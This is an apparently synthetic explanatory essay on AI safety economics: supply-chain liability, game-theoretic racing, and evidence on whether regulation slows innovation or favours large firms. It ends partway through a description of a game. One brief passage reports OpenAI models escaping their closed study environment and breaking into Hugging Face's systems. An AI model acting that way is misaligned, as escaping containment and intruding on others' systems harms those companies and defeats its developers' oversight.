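# How regulation and market design shape incentives for AI safety, and the debate over competition versus safety

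## Why would an AI company spend too little, or enough, on safety?

The economics of AI safety concerns what companies gain and lose by making artificial intelligence (AI) products less likely to cause harm, and how laws and markets change those gains and losses. Safety costs money because a company has to test its system, hold back a release when the tests go badly, and sometimes give up a profitable feature. Legislators, economists and AI companies disagree about the effects of laws that require more safety spending. Many argue that safety rules slow innovation and put the firms that obey them at a disadvantage. Others reply that the effect depends on whom a rule covers, how strict it is and whether rivals must obey it too.

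### The AI supply chain

Most AI products come from more than one company. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, one company might train a general-purpose AI model on which others can build. We call this company the developer. A specialist is a company that adapts a developer's model for a particular use, in this case by training it further on medical material (known as fine-tuning) and offering the result to patients. The patient is the user, who relies on the finished product and may use it carefully or carelessly, for instance by leaving out a symptom. Some companies are both developer and specialist. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers.

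AI developers rely on chip designers such as NVIDIA, cloud firms that rent out computing power, and suppliers of training data. The AI supply chain is the whole sequence from chips to users. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found links among about 9,700 organisations. They place one company upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. They note that "chain" is a simplification, since many firms hold several positions and user data often flows back to developers.

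This division of labour is efficient, but it separates knowledge of a model from control over how it is used. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the companies that customise a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they adapt it for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the product, but they may not know about a weakness that someone further up the supply chain has already found. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to a GPT model, which could spread to the many products that depend on it. A company's medical chatbot could start giving worse advice even though the company had changed nothing.

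A specialist that fine-tunes a developer's model pays the developer for the model and, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) explains, for the computing power that fine-tuning uses. It then has to recover that money from patients, hospitals or insurers. Sacra's *Big Tech Platforms Threaten Doctronic*, a piece of investor research, describes Doctronic, an American health company, as dependent on outside model providers for part of its system. Doctronic offers a free, anonymous chatbot and charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, according to its proposal attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient who follows bad advice from the free chat and never books a visit has paid nothing and may bear most of the harm.

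Responsibility for that harm depends on the contract. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement lets its system renew certain existing prescriptions for Utah residents. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and running the service, and it leaves patients and third parties free to sue. No upstream developer is a party to it. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings shifted the management of risk to end users, who have little practical control over it.

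### What safety earns, and what it fails to earn

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists reasons for a profit-seeking company to make its AI safe. Customers who prefer safe products will pay more for them or refuse to buy less safe ones. A bad failure damages the company's reputation. Injured people can sue, and regulators can impose fines or write harsher rules. Profit isn't the only motive, because employees and investors often care how the product affects others, and staff at technology firms have told their employers so.

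This also applies to medical chatbots. In July 2026 a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, nearly killed him. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. If courts accept that answer, such suits will do little to change what developers spend on safety. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the American Medical Association's view that physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI each bear a distinct share of responsibility. The association represents doctors, who would otherwise carry more of the blame, but its point about control is fair, because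 a doctor cannot retrain the model.

The market incentive is weakest where buyers cannot observe safety. A patient can tell whether a chatbot is quick and polite, but can hardly tell how often it misses an emergency. ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026 and had already reached millions of users when researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in 52% of the true emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. A user who tried it with the symptoms of a stroke would therefore have been reassured about its safety. Because the cases were invented,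 the 52% figure does not measure how many real patients were harmed. The study shows how much work it takes to get the information a buyer would need before paying extra for safety.

Companies can also be unaware of safety problems in their own products. A patients' foundation with no commercial motive opened its chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease to the public after six months of informal expert testing but no formal validation study. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* found mostly favourable results, but one explicitly suicidal conversation failed to trigger the emergency procedure. Greed cannot explain this failure, which a formal validation study might have caught before the launch.

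Even a buyer with perfect information would ignore some of the harm. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If a chatbot tells a man with tuberculosis that his cough is nothing, it puts the people he lives with at risk, and they are not customers of anybody in the chain. Unless somebody can make the company pay if they fall ill, it has no financial reason to spend money protecting them. Askell and colleagues use facial recognition as their example. Microsoft foresaw that others could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech. Because safeguards might cost a company more than they earned it, Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in them.

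Companies also gain from releasing a product first. An early product can win customers who find it troublesome to switch later, and its maker gets first pick of scarce data, chips and researchers. Each month of testing puts some of this advantage at risk. The size of the advantage in AI is uncertain, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers have done better in many industries because they copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. Their argument depends only on the first mover having a moderate advantage.

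### The instruments

Governments can respond through regulation, meaning binding rules that a public authority enforces, or through market design, meaning a deliberate choice of who learns what, who pays whom and who bears the losses in a market, so that self-interested decisions lead to better results. The two overlap, and most proposals for AI draw on a short list of instruments:

- A safety floor sets a legal minimum level of safety that a product must reach at a given point in the chain. A medical chatbot might have to recognise 95 out of 100 test emergencies.
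- Disclosure rules oblige a company to publish test results, report accidents or tell users that they are talking to a machine.
- Approval before release keeps a product off the market until a regulator has examined it, as with new medicines.
- Liability makes a company compensate the people whom its product harms.
- Taxes raise the price of risky conduct, and subsidies lower the price of safety work.
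- Rules on who pays auditors determine whether outside inspectors depend for their fees on the company they inspect.

Real arrangements combine them. Under its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and where they can complain, send the state monthly reports, and renew only the drugs on a fixed list. In return, Utah agrees not to enforce some of its professional licensing rules against the service for twelve months.

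### A game with two companies

None of this yet explains why a company that would like to be careful might still rush. For that, the rival has to come into the picture. Suppose that companies A and B are preparing competing products. Each can be careful, which means testing fully and releasing late, or it can rush. The profits, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
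| A is careful | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A rushes | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A earns 1 more by rushing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs. So both rush and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each had both been careful. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

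A would rush even if it were certain that B would keep a promise to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from being careful and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from rushing. The payoff from rushing is higher by 1 for every value of *p*.

A penalty does help. If the law fines a company 1.5 units for rushing, rushing earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a rushing one, while care still earns 3 and 1. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies are careful, each earns 3 instead of 2, and neither pays the fine. Any certain penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because a company gains only 1 by rushing. The law serves as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by making it costly to break. The fine must be larger if enforcement is uncertain. If the regulator catches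 only one rusher in four, the fine must exceed 4 for its average cost to exceed 1.

Customers can impose part of the penalty. Suppose buyers desert a company that rushes while its rival is careful, so that the lone rusher earns 2.5 instead of 4. Each company now does best by matching its rival, since care earns 3 rather than 2.5 against a careful rival, and rushing earns 2 rather than 1 against a rival that rushes. Both being careful and both rushing are therefore equilibria, and A does better by being careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful as well. Trust matters a great deal in such a game, which is why Askell and colleagues count it among the conditions for cooperation. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already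 made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

AI companies now describe their own position in these terms. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced a policy that had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main justification is a collective action problem. Anthropic's policy warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A company that is dropping an expensive promise has an obvious motive for describing its situation this way, so this is weak evidence that the payoffs match those in the table. Anthropic also reports that it introduced an earlier set of safeguards,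 mainly against chemical and biological weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic (2026) expects the problem to arise with stricter measures, so the dilemma, if it exists, applies only to the expensive part of safety.

The game leaves out the fact that companies meet repeatedly and can retaliate, which makes cooperation easier than a single round suggests. It also leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead, which formal models of technology races include. A more serious omission is that the table counts only the companies' own profits. If buyers cannot see safety and outsiders bear most of the harm, two rushing companies might earn 3.5 each. A large enough fine would still make both careful, but each would then earn only 3. The companies would have every reason to fight the rule, even if the public gained far more than they lost, whereas in the original game they ought to ask for it.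 Cooperation between companies can also hurt everyone else. A price war is a prisoner's dilemma too, and customers benefit when the sellers fail to escape it.

### Handicap or changed incentives

Some argue that safety rules are a handicap. The game shows this if the fine of 1.5 applies only to A, perhaps because B is based abroad. A becomes careful while B keeps rushing, so A's profit falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add an argument that does not depend on rivals. They argue that companies already do too little research, because others build on their discoveries and capture part of the value. Liability that makes companies bear much of the harm while they collect only part of the benefit will reduce research further. Bryan and Teodoridis do not oppose all regulation, and they accept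 that without any liability, companies will race to market regardless of danger.

The other position is that rules change everyone's incentives. When the same fine applies to both companies, each moves from 2 to 3. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues for enforceable, uniform standards on the ground that without them some firms will cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences, and that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest member. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches the related result that well-placed safety floors for a developer and a specialist who share revenue can leave both better off.

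Much of the disagreement is therefore over the facts of how many rivals a rule covers and how much a company gains by rushing. But the fine in the game also depends on a regulator who can tell a careful company from a rushed one, and Bryan and Teodoridis are most persuasive on this point. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long and never used the term "large language model", the technology behind today's chatbots.

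## Do safety rules slow innovation or favour the largest companies?

Critics of AI safety rules argue that compliance costs money and delays products. They say much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small firms most. They add that large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep rivals out, and may help to write them, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics also argue that a country that restrains its own developers loses ground to one that does not, and American critics are concerned about China.

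AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence on whether they slow innovation or favour the largest companies. Most of what economists know about these effects comes from rules on privacy, employment, product liability and pollution, and some of that evidence applies to AI better than the rest.

### The objection

In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI "czar", said that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would be held in a queue for testing and approval while China carried on without the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

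Even short delays can matter. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Partly in response, the British government began to assess how losing access to the best American models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. One concern was that even a brief wait could leave British companies more vulnerable to cyberattacks that use AI. Delay therefore creates its own safety risk if the product would have helped people defend themselves.

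Bryan and Teodoridis worry more about the research that regulation prevents. In the 1950s scientists and companies were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor, with very different prospects for safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not think them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis fear that a limit on the size of AI models could do similar damage, since larger models may turn out to be easier to understand and control.

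Compliance can take up a larger share of a small firm's staff. If it requires two full-time employees, that is a fifth of a ten-person start-up but one in 2,500 employees at a company of 5,000. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size are barriers to entry for everyone else.

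This has made some people suspicious of the large companies' motives. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, agreed and accused the largest AI companies of "pulling up the ladder behind them". He pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had invested in closed models and sold the computing power to run them, favoured controlled systems, while Meta, which wanted better models for its own apps, favoured open ones. Harrison is a partner at Contrary, a firm that invests in start-ups, so his own preference for light rules may also reflect his firm's interests.

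### What a safety test costs

Testing a model for safety before release costs little compared with training it. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of tests costs about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini, and 0.3% of the estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, called this a back-of-the-napkin calculation, but argued that the conclusion would hold even if it were off by a large factor.

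These figures are two years old, and testing may now be much more expensive, but the largest developers could still afford it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn, so the company takes in $235,000 in about two minutes. The table below compares the cost of testing with annual revenue, at Wilson's price and at a hundred times that price. The start-up in the first row is hypothetical, and $500 million is the revenue threshold in two American state laws.

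| Annual revenue | Tests cost $235,000 | Tests cost $23.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (a start-up) | 12% of revenue | 1,175% |
| $500 million (the legal threshold) | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| $65 billion (Anthropic) | 0.0004% | 0.04% |

Critics are right that a fixed testing cost could ruin a start-up while barely affecting Anthropic, but their argument is much weaker against a rule that exempts start-ups.

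Wilson's comparison leaves out delay, which probably costs more than the tests. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, or $3.25 billion a year. Each week of delay would then put off about $62 million in sales, more than 260 times Wilson's price for the tests. Some of those customers would buy later, but others might choose a rival. A developer should therefore care much more about how quickly a regulator works than about what the tests cost, which makes Sacks's complaint about queues stronger than the complaint about expense.

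But developers without a regulator also face delays. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from the closed setting where the company was studying them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it introduced closer monitoring and stricter isolation. A safety rule that prevented such an accident would also prevent some of the delay that followed.

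### Lessons from Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Companies had to obtain consent before collecting personal data, let people see and erase their data, and report data breaches promptly. Fines could reach 4% of a company's global revenue. The GDPR is not an AI safety rule, but its effects are easier to measure because it imposed strict duties on many digital companies on a single day.

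*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the US change from the EU change so that a worldwide slump would not count as an effect of the law. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% after the GDPR took effect, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The declines were largest for companies up to three years old.

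The comparison overstates Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America. If each side had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110, a gap of 20, although Europe had lost only ten. The data also cover only about four months under the new law. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version, partly addresses the first problem by adding a comparison with the rest of the world. It again finds a fall, with a much smaller effect between the law's enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018.

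The largest estimates concern mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply as the total, so the missing apps included some that would have been popular. Using an economic model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, would fall by 32% in the long run.

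A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group of apps unaffected by the law and probably overstates the number of exits that the GDPR caused. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is hard to find, because the law protects EU residents wherever an app's developer is based. Their survey of 650 German app developers gives some independent support. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey is strong evidence that the law had some effect, but it cannot confirm that the law removed a third of all apps.

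The GDPR also helped large suppliers, at least for a time. *Privacy and Market Concentration* follows more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other technology. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites tended to keep the best-known suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Facebook and Google gaining relative to smaller firms. By the end of 2018 these changes had faded overall but persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

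The evidence from the GDPR applies to some AI safety rules better than others. The GDPR covered small firms as well as large ones, and it limited their use of personal data, which many of them depended on for income. Among the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. By contrast, a duty to test the most powerful models covers few companies and leaves their source of income intact. The GDPR is more comparable to a rule that applies to every specialist firm, such as a minimum safety standard for all medical chatbots. Such a rule could well discourage new firms, and cautious hospitals might choose the largest companies. None of these studies puts a value on the privacy that Europeans gained, so they cannot show whether it justified the economic harm they measured.

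### Do exemptions protect small firms?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the effect of regulation depends on its contents. According to Kahn, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that would slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue, low spending on training or less capable models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

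Start-ups say these exemptions do not spare them higher compliance costs. Frazier concludes that lawmakers should look at what companies actually experience. The complaint is plausible, because a small firm can be exempt from a law and still depend on a company that is not. Jia and colleagues describe how Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple tightened the rules of their platforms and app stores shortly before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of small companies had to comply with those rules to stay in business. An AI developer could similarly pass its legal duties on to specialists by writing them into its contracts.

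Medical implants provide a clearer case. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied a sudden rise in the risk that American polymer suppliers would be sued over implants made with their materials. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly, but innovation in implants fell sharply, so the suppliers' increased risk hurt the firms that made the implants. Specialist AI firms are in a similar position, since they need a developer's model and often cannot make their own. But the polymer case involved a large increase in liability, and it does not show that a duty to publish a safety plan would have a similar effect.

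Exempting small companies from a rule can also discourage them from growing. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and meet several other obligations. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold. To check that the rule was responsible, they studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Such growth normally leads companies to innovate more, but the increase was much smaller among those just under 50 employees.

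Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is almost entirely in incremental patents, because small improvements may not earn enough to cover the tax. For a company with 49 employees and a profit of €1 million, growing past the threshold would cost roughly €26,000 a year. If an improvement required two new employees, it would not be worth making for an extra €20,000, but it would be for €200,000.

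For AI, the French result is a reason to worry about badly placed thresholds more than about thresholds in general. France has many companies with nearly 50 employees, whereas few AI developers have revenues near $500 million. At Wilson's price, tests would cost a company of that size 0.05% of its revenue, which is too little to stop it from growing. If compliance cost several per cent of revenue, the French result would be a serious warning. Thresholds based on computing power might be easier to avoid, because a developer could train a model just small enough to escape the rule. But if the French pattern held, a developer expecting a large leap in capability would cross the threshold anyway, so the rule would still cover the models that matter most for safety.

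### When rules lead to more research

Legal pressure can also increase innovation. A 1993 study of manufacturing firms found that low to moderate product liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level of liability in the sample, these costs raised the intensity of research and development by 15%. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to design a safer product, but it may do better to leave the market if the expected payments are large enough.

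More recent work on medical devices shows that both reactions can occur together. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits, the companies sued introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms selling the same type of device. These firms did not patent less, and the decline did not spread to other types of device. Litigation therefore appears to harm innovation when innovation is measured by product launches, but may not when it is measured by patents. The same measurement problem would arise in AI, where a developer could release fewer models while doing more safety research.

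It is hard to say where AI companies now lie on the curve from the 1993 research. Its general shape probably applies to AI, because it depends on incentives that AI developers share with other manufacturers, but the 15% figure does not, since it reflects the liability that the firms studied faced at the time. A chatbot maker that expects to win nearly every lawsuit is on the low-liability side of the curve, where more liability should increase research.

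In 1991 Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental regulation could make companies more competitive by pushing them to find improvements they had overlooked. Economists have since tested this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, on pollution rules. The weak version holds that such rules stimulate innovation. The strong version adds that the innovation improves business performance, in some cases by more than the rules cost.

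The evidence supports the weak version fairly well. Ambec et al. (2013) review the evidence and conclude that environmental regulation and innovation generally rise together, though the strength of the link varies. Jaffe and Palmer, for example, found that a 1% increase in the cost of reducing pollution was associated with a 0.15% increase in research spending, but with no significant change in the overall number of patents. Studies that count only environmental patents usually find an increase. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and also found a positive effect on green innovation. An increase in green innovation is less surprising than an increase in all innovation would be, because companies that have to reduce pollution have a direct reason to invent ways of doing so.

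The evidence for the strong version is mixed. Ambec et al. describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which stricter rules led to environmental innovation that improved business performance, but the direct cost of the rules outweighed this gain. Timing seems to matter too. In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and by the fourth had more than made up the loss. Most studies measure a rule's effect only in the same year as the rule, so they would miss such a recovery.

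*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for individual companies or industries. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that regulation always seriously damages competitiveness, though they don't prove that the true effect is zero.

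For AI, the weak version is the more useful guide. If the law requires models to resist misuse, developers will probably do more research on how to achieve that, but there is less reason to expect the research to pay for itself. Pollution is often a sign of wasted fuel or materials, so a factory that cuts it may save money. Safety testing doesn't save computing power in the same way. Safety research could still pay for itself if it made models more reliable and brought in customers. Wilson argues this, citing aviation and food, where people buy partly because they trust that somebody has tested the product.

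Porter's conditions also apply to AI. He wanted rules that leave the method to industry, reward continuous improvement and keep uncertainty low. Bryan and Teodoridis similarly recommend regulating goals instead of methods, based on the history of nuclear power. For example, a rule could require a medical chatbot to recognise 95 of 100 test emergencies and let the company decide how to achieve that. A rule that required a particular training technique could leave companies stuck with it after someone had found a better one.

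### When stricter expectations help new companies

Safety demands can even make it easier for a new company to challenge a large one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of an incumbent and a new company. Each company trains an AI system on a set of examples and chooses, for each example, whether to teach the system the best-performing answer or the safest one. Customers choose whichever system performs better, but a company's reputation suffers if its system is too unsafe.

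Let α be the share of examples with the best-performing answer, and let *L* measure how far the two kinds of answer differ on average. If the incumbent has unlimited data, its system learns a blend of the two, with a performance loss of (1 − α)²*L* and a safety violation of α²*L*. If the incumbent must keep the violation within a limit τ, its best choice is α = √(τ/*L*), which leaves a performance loss of (√*L* − √τ)². More data cannot reduce this loss, because it comes from the conflict between the two aims.

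A new company that faces no safety limit can set α = 1 and aim only at performance. Its remaining problem is a shortage of data. With *N* examples, its loss is roughly *N*^(−ν), where ν describes how quickly more data improves the system. It matches the incumbent when the two losses are equal, which gives, up to a constant,

*N* = (√*L* − √τ)^(−2/ν).

This number is finite, so the new company can catch up with an incumbent that has infinite data. With *L* = 1 and ν = 0.34, a value that Jagadeesan and colleagues borrow from research on language models, a τ of 0.64 gives the incumbent a loss of 0.04, and the new company needs about 13,000 examples. If the limit tightens to 0.49, the incumbent's loss rises to 0.09 and the new company needs only about 1,200 examples, roughly one-eleventh as many. The absolute numbers mean little, since real models train on vastly more data, but the comparison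 shows how strong the effect can be.

When the incumbent's data are limited, the advantage depends on the size of the incumbent's dataset. If that dataset is small, the new company needs about as much data as the incumbent. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the amount the new company needs rises more slowly, in proportion to the dataset's size to the power 0.75, and eventually stops rising.

The result holds only if the new company faces a weaker safety limit than the incumbent. Jagadeesan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, and that the public is more likely to notice a large company's failures. But the new company's advantage shrinks quickly as the limits approach each other. Each time the difference in achievable performance halves, the new company needs about eight times as much data, rising to about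 fifteen times at later halvings. If both face the same limit, no finite amount of data lets the new company match an incumbent with unlimited data.

The model supports Amodei's claim that rules can favour smaller competitors, but the rules do so there by letting those competitors be less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn of a "race to the bottom for safety". This trade-off may be acceptable if small companies' systems can do little harm, but it is a bad one if a small company can build a dangerous system. In that case, an exemption based on capability makes more sense than one based on revenue. The model also leaves out compliance costs, customers who would pay for safety, and whether a new company survives after entering the market.

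### Does the incumbent gain from the rule?

Suspicions of regulatory capture arise because an incumbent can have good reason to ask for a rule that costs it money, if the rule also keeps competitors out. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 if it has the market to itself and 70 if a start-up enters, and the start-up would earn 5. A rule that costs each company 10 keeps the start-up out, because it would now lose 5 by entering. The incumbent earns 90 after paying for the rule, which is 20 more than it would have earned with a competitor and no rule.

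If the start-up is exempt, it enters and earns 5, and the incumbent's profit falls to 60. An incumbent that cared only about profit would oppose this version of the rule. Whether a proposal exempts start-ups is therefore better evidence about capture than which company proposed it. Anthropic's support for revenue thresholds counts against the simplest form of Sacks's accusation, although this evidence is weaker if contracts pass the costs on to exempt firms.

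A large company can also gain from rules that burden a rival that is not small. Miller's strongest point concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Start-ups use them to avoid paying for training or for access to a closed model. If safety rules kept these models off the market, some of their users would have to buy from companies such as Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that address the particular risks of open-weight models but still leave room for them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how strict those rules are. That does not show that the risks are imaginary, but legislators should want evidence about them from someone else.

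The way pollution permits are allocated can favour established companies. Ambec et al. discuss schemes that give existing polluters their emission permits for free. A new factory has to buy its permits, which makes entry relatively more expensive. The established firms may also profit from the restriction, because prices rise when the industry produces less. An AI licence that existing developers received automatically but newcomers took a year to obtain would similarly favour established companies.

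Kahn replies to Sacks that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although all of them must comply with food safety and employment rules that large chains find easier to manage. This shows that rules need not destroy competition, but a restaurant is cheap to open compared with a frontier AI company. Wilson and Amodei both attribute concentration in AI mainly to the cost of computing power. If they are right, removing the safety rules would not bring many new companies to the frontier. A badly designed rule could also do more harm in AI than in the restaurant business, because AI has fewer competitors to lose.

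### How much ground would be lost to China?

Sacks's argument about China depends on how far ahead the United States is and how much a rule would slow it down. Kahn's account of the dispute gives no figure for either. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the delay would be trivial or decisive, but we can work out how the answer depends on them.

How much a testing rule slows developers depends on whether they can keep working on the next model during the review. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a new rule holds each of their models for one month of testing before release. If work on the next model continues in the meantime, every release comes a month later than it would have, so the lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. If each review also delays the start of the next model, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after six models.

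A rule that slows research itself shrinks the lead for as long as it applies. If American progress slows by 10% and Chinese progress does not change, a six-month lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and disappears after five years. With a 25% slowdown, it disappears after two years. A single two-week pause by all American developers would shorten the lead by about a thirteenth. These calculations probably overstate the loss if Chinese companies learn from American models, because slower American releases would then slow Chinese progress too. They understate it if researchers or investors leave for a country with fewer rules.

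Kahn disputes the assumption that China has no constraints on AI. China's rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than those in the United States. These rules show that the Chinese government is willing to regulate AI companies, but labelling a video takes much less time than testing a frontier model, so we can't infer from them whether China would accept the delay that testing would cause.

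The effect on competition also depends on whether a rule covers only a country's own companies or every product sold there. The GDPR applies to firms outside Europe if they process the data of people in the EU. An American law could similarly require safety tests for every powerful model sold in the United States, whoever made it. Chinese companies would then have no regulatory advantage over American ones in the American market, though they would still have one in countries without such a law. Open-weight models are harder to cover, since people can download them without buying anything.

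A delay in public release does not have to delay military use either. Wilson points out that security agencies can use a model before the public does, through agreements with its developer. Kahn mentions exempting models built for national security but thinks it is probably a bad idea, and notes that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. Military access would not help an ordinary American company compete with a Chinese one, so this reply addresses only the strategic part of Sacks's objection.

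Evidence from other industries suggests that countries with strict rules lose some business. According to Ambec et al., more recent research finds that stricter environmental rules make countries somewhat less competitive, but the effect is too small to be the main reason trade and investment move. The GDPR studies suggest a larger effect on young technology companies. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that established American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds in Europe or to invest there alone. When such investors withdraw, start-ups may lose advice and contacts as well as money. An AI rule that exempted young companies would avoid some of this damage if investors believed the exemption would last.

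## Which company in the supply chain should a safety rule bind?

A legislator who wants safer medical chatbots could exempt young companies, but must still decide whether, among the remaining companies, the rule should apply to the specialist that sells the chatbot, the developer of the underlying model, or both. The specialist seems better placed to take on the duty because it knows the patients and controls what reaches them, but the developer may do less safety work of its own if it knows the specialist has that duty.

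Laufer and colleagues built a mathematical model of this reaction. They found that a lenient floor on the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no rule would, an effect they call backfiring, and that suitable floors on both companies can raise safety and each company's profits. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, includes a simple game in which safety is the only quality the companies can improve. Later versions concentrate on a game that also includes performance.

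### How the game works

One developer and one specialist make a product together, in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
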